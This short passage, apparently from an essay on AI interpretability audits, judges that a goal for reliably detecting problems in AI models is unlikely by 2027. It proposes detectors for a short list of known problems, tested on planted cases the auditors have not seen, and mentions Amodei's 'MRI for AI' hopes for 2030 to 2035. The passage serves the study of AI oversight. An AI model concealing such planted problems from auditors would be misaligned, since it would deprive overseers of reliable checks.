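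On this evidence, the goal is unlikely to be met in 2027. A narrower version looks achievable, with detectors for a short list of known problems and published rates of misses and false alarms on planted cases that the auditors have not seen. Amodei separately bet on a sophisticated "MRI for AI" by 2030 to 2035, and nothing in the audits so far rules that out.
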